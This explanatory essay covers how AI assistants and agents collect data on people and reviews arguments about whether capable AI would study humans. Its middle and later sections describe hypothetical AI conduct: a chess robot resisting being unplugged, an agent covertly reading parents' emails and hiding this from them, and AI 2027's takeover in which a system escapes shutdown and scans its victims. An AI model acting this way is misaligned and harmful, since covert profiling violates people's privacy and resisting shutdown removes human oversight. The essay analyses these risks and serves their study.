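# Data collection on people by AI systems: incentives, means and ethical constraints

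## What counts as collecting data on people, and who does it

An AI system collects data on people when it gathers information about particular individuals, or when someone uses it to do so. This happens in any conversation with a chat assistant, and on a larger scale when a system reads a user's email or searches the web for a name. Privacy lawyers, research ethicists and people who study the risks of advanced AI all write about it, but they often mean different things. A lawyer may mean a company's logs, while an AI safety researcher may mean a machine that learns how to influence its users.

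Personal data means any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. It does not have to include a name, since "the chemistry teacher at the village school who asked about insomnia" may well point to exactly one person. It also includes false information, so a wrong guess that the teacher drinks is personal data about her, just as a correct guess would be.

Suppose the teacher opens ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat assistant, every evening. At first she asks it for worksheets, but after some weeks she also tells it about her bad nights and a quarrel with her sister.

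### Four kinds of data

Some of what the service holds about her is information she knowingly typed, such as that she sleeps three hours a night. Her sister does not know what she typed, and people who confide in an assistant often disclose other people's affairs along with their own. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey report from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, quotes respondents on what they tell an AI and usually keep from others. One described arguments with a boyfriend about intimacy, and another had asked how to communicate with a nine-year-old grandson, though neither the boyfriend nor the grandson took part in those conversations.

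Other data are records of behaviour. The service can log when she opens the app, how long she stays, which answers she copies and which she abandons halfway. She produces these records just by using the app. Most are trivial on their own, but months of them together may reveal a good deal about her, for instance that she is awake at three in the morning on most school nights.

Data on people can also include inferences, which are conclusions that a person or system draws from other data. ChatGPT routinely makes them. It used to rely on a list of saved memories, which tended to go out of date. In April 2025 OpenAI added what it calls "dreaming", a background process that learns from many conversations and builds up the assistant's memory of the user. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) lists past conversations, uploaded files and, if the user has connected it, Gmail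 as sources. The Decoder gives the example of ChatGPT picking up that a user likes wildlife photography and quiet restaurants, then planning a holiday around those tastes. It also reports that the score for taking personal preferences into account rose from 31.4 to 71.3 percent with the new memory. Assembling or inferring a picture of one person from scattered data is called profiling.

The teacher has less control over what the assistant infers about her than over what she tells it. Even if she never mentions her health, a pattern in her messages may suggest something about it. She can correct the inference afterwards if she gets to see it. ChatGPT has a summary page for this purpose, a control that shows some of the context behind a personalised answer, and temporary chats that neither use nor update the memory. These features govern what the assistant remembers when it answers her, not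 what the company keeps. Axios points out that AI services may store prompts, depending on the service and its settings.

The remaining kind of data comes from trying something on a person and watching the result. Companies do this with A/B tests, experiments that show different versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compare what they do. Suppose, as an invented example, that OpenAI wants to know whether people come back more often when the assistant ends its replies with a question. OpenAI couldn't learn this from its logs alone, because the assistant may ask more questions of talkative people, who would have come back anyway. So it gives the closing question to a randomly chosen half of users, and a week later compares how many in each half returned. Because the split is random, the two halves should be alike on average in everything else, and a difference too large to be luck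 must come from the question. The teacher sees only one version and probably never learns that there was another.

In a survey by the polling company Gallup, young people who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness (Gault, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 2026). The researchers cautioned that they could not say whether loneliness leads young people to AI, whether AI companionship changes their social lives, or whether something else explains both. Finding out would take an experiment that gives AI companions to some teenagers, chosen at random, withholds them from others, and compares how lonely each group becomes. Most people would have questions before allowing such an experiment. Its participants would clearly be what research ethics calls human subjects, which are living people from or about whom a researcher obtains information, in this case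 by intervening on them.

An experiment need not be so formal, and nobody has to call it one. Suppose the assistant gives the teacher strict advice about sleep on Monday and she stops replying. On Tuesday it tries a gentler tone and she does the breathing exercise. If the system retains that gentleness works on her, it has learned something by acting on her and observing the effect. This is weak evidence, since there is no comparison group and she may just have been more tired on Tuesday, but the system has still done more than record what she chose to say. An experiment seems to require that something about her treatment varies and that somebody or something learns from how she responds. Without the second condition, every remark in every conversation would be an experiment.

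### From assistants to agents

In all of this, the teacher types and the assistant replies. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or email. The underlying model writes an instruction, such as to search the inbox for a certain word. Ordinary software carries out the instruction and returns the result, which the model reads before writing the next one. This loop continues until the agent completes the task or stops without finishing. OpenAI presented Dots, an agent for consumers, in September 2026. *The 5 biggest announcements from OpenAI's blockbuster AI conference* (Scribner, 2026) reports that users assign Dots tasks, connect it to their other apps and leave it to work in the background. OpenAI says that Dots can learn what matters to a user over time.

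Agents change data collection considerably. If a teacher asks an agent to organise a class trip, it may read forty emails from parents, some of which mention allergies, divorces or unpaid bills. She gave permission once, when she connected her mailbox, and the agent then reads each email without her seeing, though the parents never gave permission. An agent also writes to people and waits for their answers, so it has opportunities to learn by trying things and observing the responses, which a search engine lacks.

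### Three collectors

The most familiar collector is an organisation that gathers data through an AI system. OpenAI, for example, decides what ChatGPT records, which versions of it to test and on whom. An organisation may want data to repair faults, train its next model or earn money. Less than 200 days after OpenAI began selling advertisements in ChatGPT, its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put their revenue at $1 billion a year, assuming the pace of August 2026 continues. That gives the company a commercial reason to know its users, though the revenue figure does not show which parts of a chat, if any, help to choose the advertisement. An organisation's plans for its data can also change. Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented personalities, filed for bankruptcy protection in mid-October 2026. Phillips, a scholar of technology law at the University of Leicester,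 warns in *The Ticker Tape* that the platform's large store of intimate conversations, some of them with very young users, may now be sold or licensed. Governments and employers can also collect data through AI systems.

A system can also draw information out of people because of how it was trained to respond to them. Developers commonly have people rate a model's replies and then adjust the model so that well-rated replies become more likely. If raters like replies that include questions such as "How did the job interview go?", training will make such questions more likely. The model doesn't need a plan for using the answers, and the questions would continue even if the company deleted every answer within the hour.

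Some AI safety researchers also worry about a system that collects data on people because doing so helps it pursue a goal of its own. A system has a goal of its own in this sense, whether or not it is conscious, if it steers towards an outcome that neither its developer nor its user chose, or if it pursues an assigned outcome by means that nobody asked for. Such a system would have a reason to collect data wherever it could expect to decide better by learning something first. Decision theorists call this expected improvement the value of information. For example, a system that aimed to keep the teacher's approval would benefit from finding out which kinds of flattery she sees through.

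Different collectors stop for different reasons. An organisation stops when its managers change the policy or a court makes them. A model that collects data out of trained habit will continue under a new privacy policy until someone retrains it or filters its output. A system with its own goal would stop once the information was no longer useful to it, and might look for another source if someone blocked the first. So a remedy that works on one collector may not work on another, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others. For example, a company's profiting from personal data does not show that its model has a goal of collecting it.

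One exchange can still serve all three. The teacher asks for help with a message to her sister. The assistant writes a draft, then asks what she is afraid her sister will say. She answers with two paragraphs about their mother's illness. The assistant may have asked only because of its training. The company now has the answer on its servers, the background process may add the mother's illness to the assistant's memory, and the closing question could be one version in an A/B test. If the system had a goal that her trust would advance, it would now have more information about how to win that trust.

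The transcript and the teacher's experience would be the same in every case, which limits what surveys of users can show. In a survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 27% of the Americans surveyed said that their chatbot at times wants to keep them talking. They may well be describing something real, but a trained habit, a design decision and a goal inside the system would all give that impression. Telling these apart would require the company's documents, the details of the training, or controlled tests of the model.

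### How many people use assistants, and how much they tell them

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on 29 September 2026 that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week (Rocha, *1,2 mil milhões de pessoas usam o ChatGPT todas as semanas*, 2026). CTV News reported the company's earlier figures of 900 million for late February and more than one billion active users, announced in July. OpenAI also said in July that these users use the technology "more deeply" as they gain confidence in it.

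These figures probably overestimate the number of people. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) points to a footnote in a study of ChatGPT's use that researchers at OpenAI and several universities published in 2025. They counted signed-in users by login and everyone else by cookies, the small files that a website leaves in a browser. A person with two accounts is counted twice, as is a signed-out user who clears their cookies and returns. It is unclear whether OpenAI still counts this way, and there is no reliable public estimate of the number of distinct people. But the figures also leave out everyone who uses only a competitor's assistant.

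More young people use AI than confide in it. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 online in 16 countries. Gault reports that 82% had used AI to look something up, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Almost 40% of the young Brazilians use AI daily, compared with 20% of those in the United States, Canada and Britain, where nearly half had used it no more than a few times in the past month. A survey in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, similarly found that a little over a third had an AI companion. According to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026), most of those who have one open up to it more readily than to certain friends or family members.

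The best figures for adults come from the Elon University survey of the polling firm YouGov's panel in May 2026. It found that 27% of American adults who use the internet are "AI companion users". This category is broader than it sounds, because it includes anyone who had used a chatbot for amusement in the past six months, and amusement was the most common of the seven purposes listed, at 66%. Only 20% of the group had turned to AI when lonely, or about one in twenty adult internet users.

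In the same group, 39% have told an AI things that they would not tell other people. That is roughly one in ten of all American adults online. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *From the 2026 survey* (2026) quotes some of their reasons; one respondent found it easier to ask questions "without feeling judged". While 73% of the group say that they are open and honest with AI, only 31% have a lot of trust, or complete trust, that the conversations are private. At least 42% must therefore be speaking openly without that trust, which is hard to explain by ignorance alone.

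### What people disagree about

Hardly anyone disputes that AI systems now take in a great deal of personal data, but people disagree about why this happens and what to do about it.

Some people think a highly capable system pursuing its own goal would have reasons to study human beings, perhaps by experiment, for as long as they can help or hinder it. Others expect such a system to learn what it needs quickly, or to simulate people well enough, and then to have little use for them as subjects. Still others think this is the wrong thing to worry about, because companies and governments already have the motives that matter.

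People also disagree about whether a company that releases an AI system to the public, and varies and improves it by watching what people do, should have to meet the same ethical standard as university researchers. Researchers who want to try something on people normally need informed consent, which is agreement freely given by someone who knows what will be done and what the risks are. They also need approval from an ethics board, a committee that reviews the study before it starts. Phillips argues that companion AI already amounts to experimentation on people without their consent. The opposing view is that this is product testing, which every business does, and that research rules would burden it for little gain.

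Much of this depends on facts. How much can a present-day system find out about somebody like the teacher from her own words or the open web? Do such systems ever collect data or run trials on people when nobody has asked them to? When an organisation collects the data, how far does the law in Europe, China and the United States actually stop it?

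## The view that capable AI systems would have reasons to study people

The argument that capable AI systems would study people is based on instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help it achieve another goal. The argument does not depend on the system being curious about people or hostile to them, or on its ultimate goal involving them. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will show certain "drives", such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources, unless somebody explicitly counteracts those drives.

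Omohundro's usual example is a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. The robot can't win games if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. It could also use money to pay for chess books and tutors. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) adds information to the resources such systems would have reason to acquire, and expects them to get it by trading, spying, breaking in or building better sensors.

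Some of this information would be about people. In Omohundro's story, the chess robot tries to stop the roboticist permanently if it believes he will keep trying to unplug it. The robot can plan better if it first finds out whether he will. It would presumably also win more games if it knew which openings each of its human opponents plays badly.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the argument a more careful form, which he calls the instrumental convergence thesis. He argues that some intermediate aims would raise an agent's chance of achieving many different final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" for these aims because people can have good reason to do something, such as filing a tax return, without having a drive to do it. He expects agents to value many kinds of information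 in the same way, because it is useful to them.

Neither Omohundro's essay nor Bostrom's paper singles out the study of people. Their argument extends to it only with the further premise that people are among the things that most affect whether a plan succeeds. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that humans might be threats to such an agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go into more detail in *Instrumental Convergence*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, a supplement to their book on superintelligence. In their account, people could shut the system down or build a rival to it. Early on, the system might also need to hire people for small tasks without letting them know about each other. Yudkowsky and Soares do not list studying people as a separate aim, but it is hard to see how the plan could work without it, since a system that must avoid alarming its overseers has to know what alarms them.

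AI systems could also use people to act in the physical world and collect data there. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, discusses Tactus in *Import AI 480*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research. Tactus is a thin knitted glove from Meta that records fingertip pressure and hand position, even when an object hides the hand from a camera. Clark imagines an AI system that runs on stolen computing power and has some goals it can only achieve in the physical world. It might pay people to wear such gloves, so that it could correct their movements as they worked and gather data from them at the same time. Clark says he is not endorsing this future. The wearers would have agreed to a job, though perhaps without knowing who their employer was.

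A superintelligence could simulate human beings to learn about their psychology, and some of its experiments on them might be cruel. *On mindcrime* (Thomas, 2017) takes this scenario from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom calls the harm to the simulated people "mindcrime". The scenario assumes that human psychology is worth a lot of computing power to such a system. The system would presumably also need data on real people to make the simulations accurate.

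### What a piece of information is worth

Decision theorists define the value of information exactly, as the difference between two expected results:

value of information = best expected result with it − best expected result without it

"Best" means that in both cases the decision-maker does as well as it can with what it knows.

Suppose the agent that organises the chemistry teacher's class trip now has to get the parents to sign a permission form. Half of the parents are practical and half are anxious, but the agent does not know who is which. Message A lists the costs and times. It persuades 60% of practical parents and 20% of anxious ones. Message B is about supervision and first aid, and does the reverse. Each parent gets one message. (The numbers are invented.)

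If the agent knows nothing about the parents, the best it can do is send everyone the same message, which persuades 60% of one half and 20% of the other, or 40% overall. If it knew each parent's type, it would always send the right message and persuade 60%, a gain of 20 percentage points. If it could only guess each parent's type from their old emails, and guessed correctly 80% of the time, it would persuade 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20%, or 52%. Reading the emails would therefore gain it 12 more signatures per hundred parents than knowing nothing.

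This calculation does not depend on what the signatures are for. A system collecting them for a fraud would gain the same 12 points from the same emails. The argument can therefore cover many goals, including goals that seem harmless.

The agent could also run a small experiment a week earlier, asking each parent for a small favour in the brisk style of message A and noting who agrees. If parents respond to the favour at the same rates as to the form, a parent who agrees has a 75% chance of being practical, and one who does not has a two-thirds chance of being anxious. Sending message A to those who agreed and message B to the rest persuades 48% of parents, 8 points more than without the experiment. Parents would notice only a small, odd request.

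Information can also be worth nothing. Suppose that 90% of the parents are practical. Sending message A to everyone now persuades 56%, and the old emails don't help, because even when they suggest that a parent is anxious, there is still about a 69% chance that the parent is practical. The agent should therefore send message A anyway. Bostrom writes in a note that information that will never affect any decision has zero value. In the idealised model, its value is also never negative, because a decision-maker can always ignore what it has learned. So if gathering and using data on people had no drawbacks, an ideal agent would never have an instrumental reason to refuse the data, and it would have a reason to want them wherever they might change what it does.

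### Learning about someone and changing someone

The agent in this example takes the parents as they are. It might do even better if it could make the anxious ones less anxious, but that would be an interest in changing the parents rather than in learning about them. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the two using causal influence diagrams.

Such a diagram consists of labelled points joined by arrows that never form a loop. One point stands for the system's decision, one or more for its utility (the quantity it tries to maximise), and the rest for facts about the world. An arrow from one fact to another means that the first affects the second. An arrow from a fact to the decision means that the system has access to that fact when it decides.

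To test whether a fact could have value of information, one draws an arrow from it to the decision, as though the system could observe it. One then asks whether knowing the fact would still give the system information about its utility, given the decision and everything else it observes. The fact has no value to the system if every route from it to the utility is blocked, but may have value if a route stays open. Everitt and colleagues prove that no test based only on the diagram can do better. The test applies only to facts that the decision does not affect, so it covers what a parent is like before the message but not how she reacts to it.

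They illustrate the test with a hypothetical university that predicts applicants' grades. Race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of her education, and her education determines her grade. Gender has no effect. A system that knows the student's school cannot predict her grade any better by also knowing her race, because race affects the grade only through the school. But if the designers hide the school from the system, knowing her race may improve the prediction. Removing one source of data can therefore create a reason to look for another, which matters for anyone who hopes to limit collection one category at a time.

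Their other example is a system that chooses posts for a user to maximise clicks, using a model of her original opinions. The posts may change her opinions, and the changed opinions then affect what she clicks. Her original opinions pass the test for value of information because the system can choose better posts if it knows them better. But it cannot alter them, because they come before its decision.

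Everitt and colleagues say that a system has an instrumental control incentive on something, such as a user's opinions after reading posts, if influencing it is a way to gain utility. Formally, the incentive exists if, under every optimal way of deciding, the system's expected utility would be different if this one thing had turned out as it would under a different decision, with everything else left alone. The simpler test on the diagram is whether a path of arrows leads from the decision, through the user's opinions, to the utility. Here one does, from posts to changed opinions to clicks. For example, an emotional user may be easier to predict, so the system may get more clicks by showing posts that stir strong feelings.

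An AI system's reason to learn about someone depends on what she can tell it about its prospects, while its reason to change her depends on whether it can improve those prospects by acting through her. A system can have one reason without the other. For example, a bulk mailer that sends the same frightening advertisement to everyone tries to change people without learning about any of them. The two reasons can also strengthen each other, since a system that knows what upsets a user is better at upsetting her.

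Everitt and colleagues also show how to remove the incentive to change the user. The designers reward the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts, rather than for real clicks. The model has to predict what the original user would click, for example by estimating how often she would click each post if it were offered alone. Changing her opinions then earns the system no extra reward. But training the model still requires data on her, so the redesign does more to protect her opinions than her privacy.

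Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limits. Whoever draws the diagram must already know what affects what. The diagram also can't show how strong an incentive is, so a reason to learn about the user looks the same whether acting on it would gain a thousandth of a click or a thousand clicks.

### Studying people in order to serve them

The system described so far studies people to get something from them. A system whose only goal was to help people would also have a reason to study them, and arguably a stronger one.

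Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues formalized this idea as what AI researchers now call assistance games. A person and a machine play together and receive the same payoff, which depends on what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. The machine starts with a range of guesses about this and revises them as it watches what the person does. It has no goal apart from the person's, so it must learn about the person to do almost anything well.

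Suppose the teacher's agent must choose between a cheap hostel and a quiet one, and thinks she is equally likely to prefer either. The right choice is worth 10 to her and the wrong one 4, so booking without asking has an expected value of 7. If the agent asks first, the value is 10 minus the time and irritation the question causes her. It should therefore ask if that burden is less than 3, and otherwise book without asking. A good assistant of this kind asks and observes a great deal at first, and less as it becomes surer of what she wants.

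The chess robot and a machine in an assistance game both benefit from studying people, and their goals determine how they use what they learn. When the roboticist reaches for the off switch, the chess robot has a reason to predict his actions so that it can stop him. A machine in an assistance game can treat the same movement as evidence that it is about to do something the person does not want, which gives it a reason to let itself be switched off. Everitt and colleagues cite Hadfield-Menell's work on this point when they observe that designers may want a system to respond to its shutdown button.

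Under Russell's approach, the limit on how much the machine may watch a person follows from that person's preferences, and an assistance game sets no separate cap. Russell counts everything a person cares about as a preference, including being left alone. If the teacher would hate the agent to read her messages to her sister, reading them makes the outcome worse by the measure the agent is supposed to maximise.

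This limit is real but fairly soft, because the machine has to learn that she minds, and it may do so by reading the messages. It could also judge that she minds a little but would benefit a lot. The game includes only one person and one machine, so it leaves out her sister, even though the messages are also hers. If the game included more people, somebody would have to decide how to weigh the sister's objection against the teacher's convenience. A firm rule, such as never opening a private message without permission, would have to come from the designers or the law.

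### When a means becomes an end

In the arguments above, a system seeks data only because the data are useful to it. Training might also lead a system to seek information regardless of whether it is useful.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes how training could give an AI system something like a drive to gain knowledge. In this fictional scenario, a company called OpenBrain builds a series of increasingly capable agents. It first trains one of them, Agent-3, to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and then trains it to complete long tasks. Acquiring information helps with most tasks, so Agent-3 quickly learns to do it. At first it gathers information because it reasons that this will make it a better assistant. But this reasoning uses computing power and sometimes gets in the way, so further training gradually reduces it until it almost never happens. The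 model goes on gathering information, but no longer for that purpose. By the time of its successor, Agent-4, training has reinforced something like a drive to gain knowledge, along with "curiosity".

This would blur the line between a trained habit and a goal of the system's own. A chat assistant that asks about job interviews because raters liked such questions has only a habit. If it began to plan ahead to get the answers, using means nobody had asked for, it would have a goal. The change might have happened in small steps, with no obvious point at which its developers should have noticed.

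There is some evidence that training can produce unintended aims of this kind. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small neural network to find a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the network went past it and headed for the corner. It had learned to pursue the corner, which was associated with success in training, and kept doing so when the corner no longer led to the cheese. An AI system could come to pursue information in a similar way, since an agent that learns important things will usually do better in training.

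The experiment shows that a network can learn the wrong target, but not that the target is likely to be knowledge, and Kokotajlo gives reasons to doubt that it would be. Aims such as curiosity are rather specific compared with all the other things that go along with reward. The goals that the developers intended would also earn high reward, so training might settle on those instead. Three of the scenario's writers put the chance that such stand-in goals, including broadly useful ones like knowledge and power, would feature prominently in Agent-3's behaviour at 50%, 80% and 50%. These figures cover a very broad class, so the chance of a drive for knowledge in particular must be lower, perhaps much lower. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalled that the scenario's writers had given one particular guess about the AI's goal maybe 10% or 20%, and said that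 any single guess is unlikely to be right.

Even a real drive for knowledge might not include curiosity about people. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 trains on long, difficult tasks, mostly in simulations but including some real AI research. Its central drives come to include writing code that works and budgeting computing power well, so it might mainly want knowledge about code. A system trained mostly in conversation, and rewarded for working out what each user wanted, seems more likely to be curious about people. *AI 2027* does not discuss this.

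### From a reason to an action

These arguments show at most that a capable system would have reasons to want data on people, not that it would act on them. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, follows the philosopher Dmitri Gallow in distinguishing the claim that power would be useful for a wide range of goals from the claim that superintelligent agents will actually pursue it. The same distinction applies to information. A system that would benefit from data will collect them only if it has a reasonably stable goal, recognizes that the data would help, can get them, and judges that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

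Gallow also doubts the claim about usefulness. He argues that if we picked an agent's desires at random, we should not think it more likely than not to promote its own survival or gather resources. Critics reply that his simplest model includes only one decision, whereas the point of resources is to put an agent in a better position for later decisions. This dispute seems to affect the case for gathering information less than the case for most other items on Bostrom's list, because information can improve even a single decision. But the parents' emails helped only because the agent's goal depended on the parents. An agent whose goal is to calculate digits of pi has no use for the emails unless people might interrupt it or supply it with computers.

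The requirement of a stable goal is also stronger than it looks, because the definition of value of information assumes an agent that ranks all outcomes consistently and picks the best option. Kokotajlo points out that people and companies often pursue one goal in one setting and another elsewhere, and thinks that advanced AI systems may do the same. Such a system could study its users closely during a sales task and not at all during the next task.

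Collecting data also takes resources. Bostrom notes that knowledge takes time and effort to acquire and space to store, and that an agent with reliable expert advice may not need much knowledge of its own. His example of an animal that gives up cognition is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, settles there permanently and digests part of its brain. Additional data on the same person also tend to be less and less informative.

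The biggest drawback of studying people may be that they notice. Suppose some parents would find out if the agent skimmed their old emails, and would then refuse to sign anything. The agent persuades 40% of parents if it doesn't read the emails. If it does, it persuades 52% of those who don't find out. If one parent in ten finds out, the overall figure is about 47%, so reading the emails still helps. If one in four finds out, it falls to 39%, and the agent would do better not to read them. The break-even point is a detection risk of about 23%. Openness and the right to refuse can therefore protect people even from an agent that cares nothing for their privacy, as long as it needs their cooperation.

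The same calculation gives the agent a reason to hide what it is doing. If no parent could find out, the emails would be worth the full 12 points again. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, warned that a sufficiently intelligent system would treat barriers to improving itself as problems to work around, and it might treat a rule against reading people's mail the same way if breaking the rule had no consequences for it. An agent with access to a mailbox can already read a thousand emails for very little money, so cost alone is unlikely to protect anyone.

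An agent with a modest goal may also collect a lot of data. Bostrom imagines an agent that only has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use spare resources to check the count repeatedly, for as long as checking has no relevant downside and it has nothing better to do. The class-trip agent could likewise keep looking into parents who have already signed, in case one of them is about to withdraw. A deadline or a charge for each search would stop it, and so would an instruction to finish once the forms are in, if the agent follows it.

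Bostrom cautions that an agent with instrumental reasons can still be hard to predict, since it may find ways of serving its goal that have not occurred to us. Some of these might involve less study of people. In If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to prefer plans in which other agents make few or no decisions that matter, and to stop depending on humans as soon as it can. On their account, the system would have most reason to study people while they could still stop it.

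## The view that such systems would soon have little use for people as subjects

The more an agent knows about someone, the less the next fact about her tends to be worth to it. In the class-trip example, the agent had one signal about each parent, the old emails, which revealed the parent's type correctly 80% of the time. Suppose it can get more signals of the same quality, perhaps from a school questionnaire and a social media page, and that each goes wrong independently of the others. It then follows the majority. With three signals, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

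0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

The right message persuades 60% of parents and the wrong one 20%, so the agent now persuades 55.8% of them (0.896 × 60% + 0.104 × 20%).

| Signals per parent | Chance of picking the right message | Parents persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 40.0% |
| One | 80% | 52.0% |
| Three | 89.6% | 55.8% |
| Five | 94.2% | 57.7% |
| Perfect knowledge | 100% | 60.0% |

The first signal gains the agent 12 points, while the fourth and fifth together gain it less than 2. In practice, returns would usually fall faster, because signals about one person overlap. For example, a mother may have written a worried email and filled in the questionnaire during the same bad week.

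The agent also learns less from each additional person it studies. Suppose it wants to know what share of the country's parents are anxious. A random sample of 100 parents will usually give an estimate within about 10 percentage points of the truth, a sample of 400 within 5, and a sample of 10,000 within 1. Halving the error takes four times as many people. Once the agent knows how anxious parents generally react to a message about first aid, it can also apply that knowledge to parents it has never studied.

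Whether the agent stops depends on how much it costs to collect more. If a signature is worth a dollar to it, the fourth and fifth signals are together worth just under two cents per parent. That would not cover a phone call, but it might well cover reading two more emails. People also change, so what the agent knows about them goes out of date. Diminishing returns give it a reason to stop at some point, but that point comes later as collection gets cheaper.

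### Curiosity and efficiency

Human researchers often keep investigating after the results stop justifying the effort, because they enjoy finding things out. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, also on If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence probably would not. They grant that a mind with no interest in learning anything new would do badly, but say that a system could learn without enjoying discovery, by estimating how valuable a piece of information is and putting in a matching amount of effort to get it.

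An obvious objection is that nobody can predict the value of some discoveries. Someone who digs at an odd patch of soil for no reason may find buried treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people's hunches about what to investigate come from what was useful to their ancestors, and that a system could learn the same pattern explicitly. It might always investigate a strange squawk from the bathroom, but investigate discoloured soil only when doing so takes little effort. It would feel no delight in this, and could adjust its policy much faster than evolution adjusted ours.

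Yudkowsky and Soares treat boredom in the same way. In a standard textbook problem, a player faces many levers that give different rewards and has too little time to pull them all. The best strategy is to try some for a while, then settle on one. They imagine a superintelligence whose only goal is to eat tasty cheesecake. It spends a million years and a whole galaxy trying every plausible recipe, then makes the best one for the rest of time.

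A system that studied people in this spirit would have no reason to continue once further study stopped being useful. The cheesecake example is not reassuring, though, because its exploration phase uses up a galaxy. Such a system might stop studying people early in its own existence and still have studied them for longer than any of them would live.

Yudkowsky and Soares think pure calculation is the most likely outcome, but not a guaranteed one. They allow that language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, much as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*. Even then, they think a system that started out curious might replace its curiosity with a calculation, because curiosity wastes resources on things like useless puzzles.

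Their other argument covers the case where a system does want something that people can provide. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* uses the example of an AI that values symmetry. People are symmetrical and make symmetrical things such as car wheels, but the AI could rearrange the same atoms into something more symmetrical. Even if humans scored very well on its odd notion of symmetry, the people now alive would not be the best possible specimens, and letting them run around would not be the most efficient way to keep them. Chickens are still people's best source of eggs, and this led people to factory-farm them. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that happy, healthy, free people are "not the most efficient solution to almost any problem".

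A system's interest in psychology would do people good only if people were the best thing to study and leaving them free to live as they like were the most efficient way to study them. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* makes a good case that neither condition would hold for a superintelligence able to breed, confine or rebuild people at will.

For a system without such powers, I think the second condition often holds. Users of a chat assistant feed and house themselves, and they volunteer a great deal about their lives. No laboratory could collect such data as cheaply. So the argument from efficiency applies to a system that has already escaped human control, but hardly at all to one that still depends on people.

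### Musk and Alexander on a curious machine

By contrast, Elon Musk has argued that a curious AI would value people. In 2023, when the AI company xAI was new, he proposed making its AI as curious and truth-seeking as possible. He expected a system that was trying to understand the universe to be on humanity's side because "humanity is just much more interesting than not", as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming a morality into the system, since somebody would have to decide whose morality to use. He also worried that a system trained towards one set of values might easily flip to the opposite values. Musk said he would pause the development of advanced AI if he could, and described his plan for xAI as the best he had been able to think of.

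The argument that such systems would still have a use for people has some merit. A living society, unlike a record of one, keeps producing events that nobody predicted. A system that valued surprises would lose a rich source of them if it wiped people out.

In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander quotes Musk's remarks and says he feels affection for the plan. But he points out that scientists are also curious about fruit flies, and that their curiosity usually harms the flies. A maximally curious system might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or make half of humanity suffer to have a control group. It might also lose interest in happy people. Alexander writes that scientists have occasionally built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, then gone back to less pleasant experiments.

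He also doubts that leaving society intact is an efficient way to study it. He guesses that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, destroy the originals because they were inconvenient, and use the scans to run many crude simulations and perhaps a few detailed ones. After learning the general principles of intelligent life, it would move on to particle physics.

Alexander also doubts that anyone could build the system Musk wants. Training rewards behaviour that looks curious, which several different aims would produce. A system whose aim was to know the position of every atom in the solar system might explore jungles and icy moons during training. Later, with enough power, it might destroy the solar system to be certain of knowing everything there.

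Musk's hope depends on people staying interesting while they are alive and free, and on nothing else being more interesting. I find Alexander's reply convincing on both points. But even in his scenario, the system loses interest in people only after scanning every one of them, which would itself be an extremely thorough collection of personal data.

The "race" ending of *AI 2027* follows a similar course. In late 2027 a system called Agent-5 learns office politics partly from its company's emails and internal messages, and within a few months it knows everything important that happens in the company and the American government. It needs this knowledge because people could still switch it off. By 2030 people can no longer switch off its successor, which kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies "for future study or revival". The scans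 remain in a memory bank while the system does other research.

Alexander helped write this story, so its resemblance to his 2023 guess is not independent support for that guess. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares mostly expect a superintelligence to simply kill people, but they can't rule out a similar outcome, in which it keeps a digital record of them and occasionally runs a copy. They think that if it wanted minds to study, it could build more fascinating ones.

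### Can simulated participants replace real ones?

These forecasts all assume that a system could learn what it needed from models of people. Researchers have begun to test a modest version of this assumption with simulated participants, which are AI models prompted or trained to answer as a given person, or kind of person, would. The results so far differ greatly depending on whether researchers try to predict an average or an individual.

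The experiment that attracted the most attention, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), tried to simulate individuals. The researchers recruited 1,052 Americans, and an AI interviewer spoke with each of them for two hours about their life and opinions. To simulate someone, the researchers put the whole transcript into a language model's prompt and instructed the model to imitate that person. The participants and their simulations then completed the same surveys and experiments, and the participants repeated them two weeks later.

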